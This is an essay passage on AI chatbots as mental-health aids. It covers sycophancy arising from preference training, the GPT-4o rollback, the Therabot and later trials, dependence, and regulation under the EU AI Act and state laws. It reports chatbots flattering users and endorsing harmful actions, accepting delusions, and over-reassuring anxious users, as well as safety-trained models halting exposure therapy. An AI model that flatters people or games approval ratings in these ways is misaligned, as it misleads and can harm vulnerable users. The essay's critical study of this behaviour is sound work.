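Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. Carroll and colleagues trace this behaviour to the final-preference objective. When chatbots are trained on human feedback, people usually read two replies and choose the better one. They choose after the replies have already affected them, so a model can get its reply chosen by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

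OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the update had done well in trials with users, and OpenAI relied on those results.

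Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or hurting someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the model for replies that prolong quarrels.

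The evidence on mental illness is thinner. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots messages that a person with delusions, suicidal thoughts or another serious condition might write, such as a claim that the writer is dead. A good therapist neither argues nor plays along, but the models sometimes accepted the delusion as fact. They replied inappropriately at least about a fifth of the time, while human therapists replied appropriately in 93% of cases. The study used single test messages, and developers have since replaced the models. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review by Alexander Diel and colleagues that examined 119 papers and listed 22 kinds of mental health harm from chatbots. The reviewers concluded that nobody yet knows how often sycophancy occurs or how it affects users.

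Even a low rate of harm would matter. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so a harm to one user in a thousand would affect 700,000 people.

### The Therabot trial

General chatbots are not designed as therapists, and a system built for the purpose might do better. The best-known test is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on therapist-patient dialogues written by experts. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted its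 users daily to write, and for another four they could use it without prompts.

Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. Across assessments at four and eight weeks, the researchers reported large effect sizes of about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for concerns about weight and eating.

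Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% improvement in depression. That figure is the total fall in symptoms among Therabot's users, but people on the waiting list improved 43% as much without it. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the research, compares the results to those of the best cognitive therapy, but the trial had no group that saw a therapist. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list also tends to make it look more effective than it is, and participants rated their own symptoms while knowing whether they had the app. The eating disorder result is more relevant to prevention than to cure because, as *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out, that group did not have an established disorder.

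In the Therabot trial, staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. The trial is therefore good evidence for a chatbot supervised by clinicians. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that no such system was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

### Later trials

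Researchers have since compared therapy chatbots with alternatives other than a waiting list. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. Both chatbots beat no treatment by similar amounts on one depression scale (0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations), but neither clearly beat it on a second depression scale or on measures of anxiety and well-being. The therapy app did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

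An Israeli trial of a platform called Kai enrolled 995 distressed students and used a tougher comparison, weekly group sessions with a psychologist. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* reports that after three months, anxiety was about 2.2 points lower with Kai than in either the therapy groups or the waiting list. The gain remained three months later. The difference in depression disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. Kai's advantage over group therapy is less impressive than it sounds, because anxiety rose in the therapy groups as well as on the waiting list. The groups had about twenty members each, so a student could easily have sat through a session without speaking.

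Other results are mixed. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) covers a trial among women around the time of childbirth that found no improvement. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app for students and found a benefit that came mainly from more positive feelings. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combined 11 trials with 2,220 participants and found an average effect of 0.46 in the chatbots' favour, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 1.02. It estimates that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a clear harm to a very large benefit. Many of the trials also have weaknesses that could exaggerate success. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* mentions one in which the dropout rates of the two groups differed by 34 percentage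 points.

### Values and dependence

Heinz and colleagues measured symptoms, engagement, satisfaction and the bond between user and chatbot. Kuta and colleagues measured symptoms and well-being, and the reported results for Kai also include satisfaction with life. Patients' values often move towards their therapist's, but none of these measures would show whether a chatbot had changed what people thought of marriage, religion or their parents.

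They also wouldn't reveal dependence. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a therapist. They often started conversations, sometimes in the middle of the night, and Jacobson was surprised that they almost treated it as a friend. A strong bond usually helps therapy, but someone who could no longer get through an evening without the app would also rate their bond with it highly.

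Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, note that earlier evaluations rarely looked for harms such as an inflated view of oneself, which constant praise is likely to produce. Over four weeks, they studied the day-to-day functioning of people who used Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Some of the researchers work for the company behind Ash. The study also compared users only with their earlier selves, so it can't show how they would have changed without Ash.

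Research on AI companions, which people use for company more than for treatment, comes closer to measuring dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment that varied how strongly a model encouraged users to form a relationship with it. People enjoyed the conversations less as time went on, but they stayed attached. Their mood rose briefly, but their long-term well-being did not improve. Those who talked about emotional matters, as they might with a counsellor, ended up in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics.

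Observational studies suggest how dependence might develop. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users describe telling an AI companion about their troubles, feeling supported and then turning to it more and more. One felt sad to be confiding in an AI as if there were nobody else. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion app, twice about a year apart and linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Lonely people may be more likely to keep using a companion, so the study can't establish which came first.

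A therapy trial could test for dependence by taking the chatbot away. The researchers in Turkey did this with maths pupils, whose marks fell once they lost the ordinary chatbot. For Charlie, this would mean closing the app for a month and seeing whether he still calls a friend when he feels low.

### The European ban and its exemption

The EU's AI Act contains something like a counterfactual baseline. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

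The quoted words compare what a person did with what they would have done without the technique. That comparison alone would count every successful therapist as manipulative. The Act avoids this by also requiring a bad method and a bad result.

Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that guides courts in reading the Act, exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, from the ban on manipulation. The treatment must be carried out "in accordance with the applicable law and medical standards", for example with explicit consent from the patient or the patient's legal representative. The exemption does not depend on how much the patient's preferences change. A clinic that uses a chatbot to treat a phobia can rely on it if the patient agreed and the treatment follows accepted practice.

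Both supports can fail, as attempts to change gay clients' sexual orientation showed. But a profession can correct its standards, as psychiatrists did when evidence and criticism accumulated. A distance formula includes no comparable process for correcting it if it measures the wrong thing.

A companion app that Charlie downloads out of loneliness is probably outside the exemption, because nobody is giving him medical treatment. To find the app illegal, an authority would still have to show that it used a banned technique and was likely to do significant harm. According to the recital, the developer need not have intended the harm, and small harms can count if they accumulate. But it would be hard to prove that Charlie lost his friends because of a year of agreeable conversation with the app. Akbulut and colleagues argue that pre-release tests of a model should examine its manipulative behaviour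 as well as the outcome, since behaviour is what testers can reliably record in advance.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. This distinction fits badly with one of their examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and stop smoking. The Commission doesn't consider significant harm likely, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit lasts. That conclusion is sensible about smoking, but it means the chatbot escapes the ban because of the outcome it promotes, even though its method is the kind Article 5 was written to stop. A smoker who had agreed to open advice might reasonably object to hidden cues.

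### Illinois and other states

Illinois took a different approach in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Nobody may offer or advertise therapy there, including therapy by AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. They must also review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

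The Act regulates who gives therapy, not how well they do it. If a chatbot's maker sells it as therapy, it is unlawful whether it helps Charlie test his belief about his friends or flatters him. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so Nina's community could keep telling her that her doubts come from the devil.

General chatbots are the larger gap in the law. Charlie can still describe his troubles to a chatbot whose maker never mentions therapy, and ChatGPT did about as well as the specialised app in the trial by Kuta and colleagues. But an Illinois clinic apparently couldn't use Therabot, even if a psychiatrist read every message, because it holds therapeutic conversations directly with patients. The law is therefore stricter with a product that its makers have tested and submitted to supervision than with one that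 people use as a counsellor but that nobody has approved for that use.

Utah regulated mental-health chatbots in 2025 without banning them. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, and the company may not sell users' health information. A developer gets some protection from legal action by filing a policy that shows, among other things, that licensed therapists helped develop the product.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies whether or not anyone calls the product therapy. Operators must make clear that the companion is artificial if a reasonable user might think otherwise. They must also publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, report how often they referred users to crisis services. Another California law, which took effect the same day, forbids AI products from implying that a licensed health professional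 is giving the advice. These rules cover disguise and emergencies, the easiest problems to define, but not a chatbot that discloses what it is and agrees with what an adult who isn't in crisis says about his friends.

### What a therapist's profession supplies

Illinois relies on licences because a licensed therapist works under rules that a chatbot does not. Developers could copy some of them.

A licensing board checks a therapist's training and can end their career for misconduct. A regulator could likewise approve a chatbot to treat a particular condition and withdraw the approval. But a therapist changes slowly, while GPT-4o's manner changed overnight for all its users, so approval would have to cover one version of the model, with new tests after each significant update.

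Supervision is easier to copy. Trainee therapists discuss their sessions with a senior colleague, who may notice that a client has begun to repeat the therapist's opinions. Supervisors can read a chatbot's transcripts more completely than they can observe a therapist. In the Therabot trial, staff intervened or made corrections 28 times during roughly 600 hours of use. A million users with similar usage would need some 264,000 interventions, and staff would also have to find the conversations that required them. This would take a lot of labour, but far less than a million courses of therapy.

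Clinicians can also judge the quality of a session without knowing who conducted it. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* describes a study in which clinicians rated transcripts from 227 participants and preferred the company's AI agents to licensed therapists. Limbic sells the system it is announcing results for, and a well-conducted session doesn't guarantee that the patient gets better. Still, the clinicians rated how the counsellor worked, which no baseline measures. Regulators could require such ratings from independent clinicians.

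A therapist's duty of care includes acting when a client is in danger and not exploiting the client's trust. Therabot had a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line, and other apps have similar features. The ban on exploitation is harder to build in if a company earns more the longer people talk. William Miller's rule that counsellors shouldn't steer clients towards choices that benefit the counsellor would forbid such a company from encouraging another hour of conversation. A health service that paid a fixed fee per patient would remove much of the temptation. Courts could give companies another reason to take care by making them pay for harm, but a fine isn't quite the same as a therapist knowing that she personally let someone down.

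Therapists also plan for the end of therapy. They may agree on twelve sessions, space out the last few and use them to discuss how the client will cope alone. Most chatbots are available at any hour for as long as the subscription lasts. A developer could easily program a fixed course, with fewer prompts towards the end and a final review with a person. In the Therabot trial, the prompts stopped after four weeks, though users could keep using the chatbot. Without a plan, the ending may come at a bad moment. Woebot, one of the oldest therapy apps, closed to all its users on the same day in June 2025.

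These safeguards mainly put people in a position to notice bad treatment and stop it. None of them makes a counsellor good, and some licensed therapists exploit their patients.

### Comfort in place of treatment

A chatbot can also fail people by being too gentle. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder fears that she ran someone over while driving home. She asks a chatbot, which kindly assures her that she would have noticed. She feels better for ten minutes, then asks again. Each answer makes the next question more likely, because seeking reassurance is part of the disorder. A good therapist would agree with her in advance to stop answering and help her bear the uncertainty.

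*Embodied Empathy* (2026) summarises a comparison in which general chatbots reassured people too much and gave advice too early, while licensed therapists kept asking questions and drew out more detail. Warmth is the easier part of therapy for a machine to learn. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which chatbots showed remarkable empathy but struggled to fit the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy to the individual.

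Developers' precautions may add to the problem. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues this and studies dialogues from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients repeatedly describe their worst memory until it distresses them less. A model that has learned to calm anyone who sounds distressed will tend to stop patients at the point where the treatment starts to work. Penalising the model for changing people would strengthen that tendency.

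The timing of users' ratings matters too. Suppose users rate an evening of comfort 9 out of 10 that night and 5 after three months, but rate an evening of exposure work 4 that night and 9 after three months. A developer who trains on the same-night ratings will produce a chatbot that comforts users. Ratings collected after three months favour the exposure work, but they also favour a chatbot that users have come to depend on during those months.

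On a good day, the woman could instead tell the chatbot to refuse her requests for reassurance. This makes good use of her prior endorsement and resembles the agreement she would make with a therapist. But at midnight she may beg it to answer just once. A therapist who knows her can usually tell an ordinary bad night from a crisis in which the agreement should be set aside. The chatbot needs to make the same distinction, because it would be dangerous if it always refused and useless to her if it always gave in. Someone should therefore be able to check how it makes this judgement.

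### Access and restriction

Most people who need treatment don't get a good therapist. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression receive minimally adequate treatment in high-income countries, and 8% in low- and lower-middle-income ones. Waits average more than three months. Dartmouth reports that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Nearly three-quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment, so a ban would have meant that they went without help or confided in a general chatbot. Some people also say more to a machine because they don't expect it to judge them.

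Those who favour restriction can answer that the trials provide the least evidence about the people most at risk. The Kai trial excluded students with suicidal thoughts or psychosis, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. An app on the open market does not screen out such users. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* also cites a review that found no substantial benefit for depression or anxiety at three months, although Kai's effect on anxiety lasted that long. A person who believes an app is treating them may put off finding a doctor, and a desperate person cannot easily judge its advertising.

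These arguments support strict limits on unsupervised products that claim to treat illness. They give much less support to Illinois's ban on direct use under a clinician's supervision, the arrangement with the best evidence. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that more trials of Therabot are finishing or about to start in several clinical settings, and that Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company to bring it into use. Both have a financial interest in favourable rules, so independent researchers should run some of the trials. A state could permit supervised use for mild depression while it awaits the results. As a condition, clinics would have to follow patients for a year after chatbot treatment ends and publish how many relapsed, how many went back to the chatbot and whom the others now turn to for support.
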